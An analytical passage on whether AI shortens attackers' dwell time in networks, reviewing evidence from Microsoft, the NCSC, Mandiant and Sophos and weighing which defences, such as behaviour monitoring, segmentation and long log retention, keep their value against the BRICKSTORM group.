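Defenders are already using AI to find flaws before attackers do, but it is hard to turn this into shorter stays for attackers. The NCSC's chief executive said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But attackers can learn from each patch where the flaw was, and Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before it falls, because organisations cannot install fixes as fast as others find flaws.

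We lack evidence on whether similar organisations discover intruders sooner with AI than without it. Microsoft, the NCSC, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues do not make this comparison. Victims discovered the intrusion themselves in a larger share of Mandiant's 2025 cases than the year before, but Mandiant doesn't attribute this to AI. The agents that defended simulated networks detected most attackers within an hour, but no human defenders faced the same attacks.

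Sophos found a 16% increase in the time between an attacker's first attempt to reach the servers that control a company's accounts and the attacker's discovery. This could be because attackers reached those servers sooner, even if defenders took no longer to discover them overall. The median time to reach the servers fell by 70% to 3.4 hours, so if it was previously about 11 hours, attackers arrived nearly eight hours earlier. The increase is not evidence that defensive AI failed, and Sophos does not say how many of the victims used it.

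### Which defences keep their value

Defences that recognise a particular file or internet address are weakened most when attackers can replace their tools with little effort. Against the BRICKSTORM group, these defences were already nearly useless. Yoder and colleagues found no malware sample or control address that the group had used against more than one victim, so a warning from one organisation could not identify the intruder at another. AI cannot make such warnings much less useful against this group, but it could help less capable groups work the same way. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected skilled attackers to experiment with automating rapid changes to their malware and infrastructure, which would make them harder to track.

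Some signatures last longer. Mandiant found BRICKSTORM files on appliances most effectively by searching for patterns shared by different versions. Some customers found the backdoor by searching their backups, which in several cases held copies that the intruders had already removed from the live system. These searches work until an attacker changes the underlying program, so they will also lose value if models make it easy to write a new program for every victim, as some analysts think is starting to happen.

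Behaviour monitoring can still catch an intruder who has replaced his backdoor. To read a victim's email, for example, he still has to reach the mailboxes and send data out of the network. A network appliance has few reasons to contact the internet beyond updates and fault reports, so any other internet traffic from it deserves investigation, whichever program produced it. But an intruder who uses valid passwords and works slowly may look like an administrator. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that the spread of legitimate AI agents could make unusual activity harder to recognise.

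Segmentation, which divides a network with internal barriers, does not require defenders to recognise the intruder. A cheaper tool gives him no new route through a barrier that is fully closed. The simulated military network with strict barriers resisted attack much better than the loosely divided company network, although the comparison has the problems already described. In real networks, barriers often have forgotten exceptions, and AI may be good at finding them. Segmentation also limits what an intruder can reach more than how long he can stay. Kutscher recommends the strictest limits for the systems that manage virtual servers. The BRICKSTORM group repeatedly reached these systems with valid credentials.

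Keeping logs for a long time is useful no matter how often attackers change their tools, and becomes more useful if stays grow longer. When investigators publish a new sign of an intrusion, a company with two years of logs can check for it across the whole of an average BRICKSTORM stay, while a company with 90 days of logs can check only that period. Kutscher advises sending logs from network appliances to a central system, because the appliances have little storage and the logs have to be somewhere the intruder cannot easily erase them. Few companies have had the staff to search two years of logs every time a new warning appears, and AI could make these searches much more practical.
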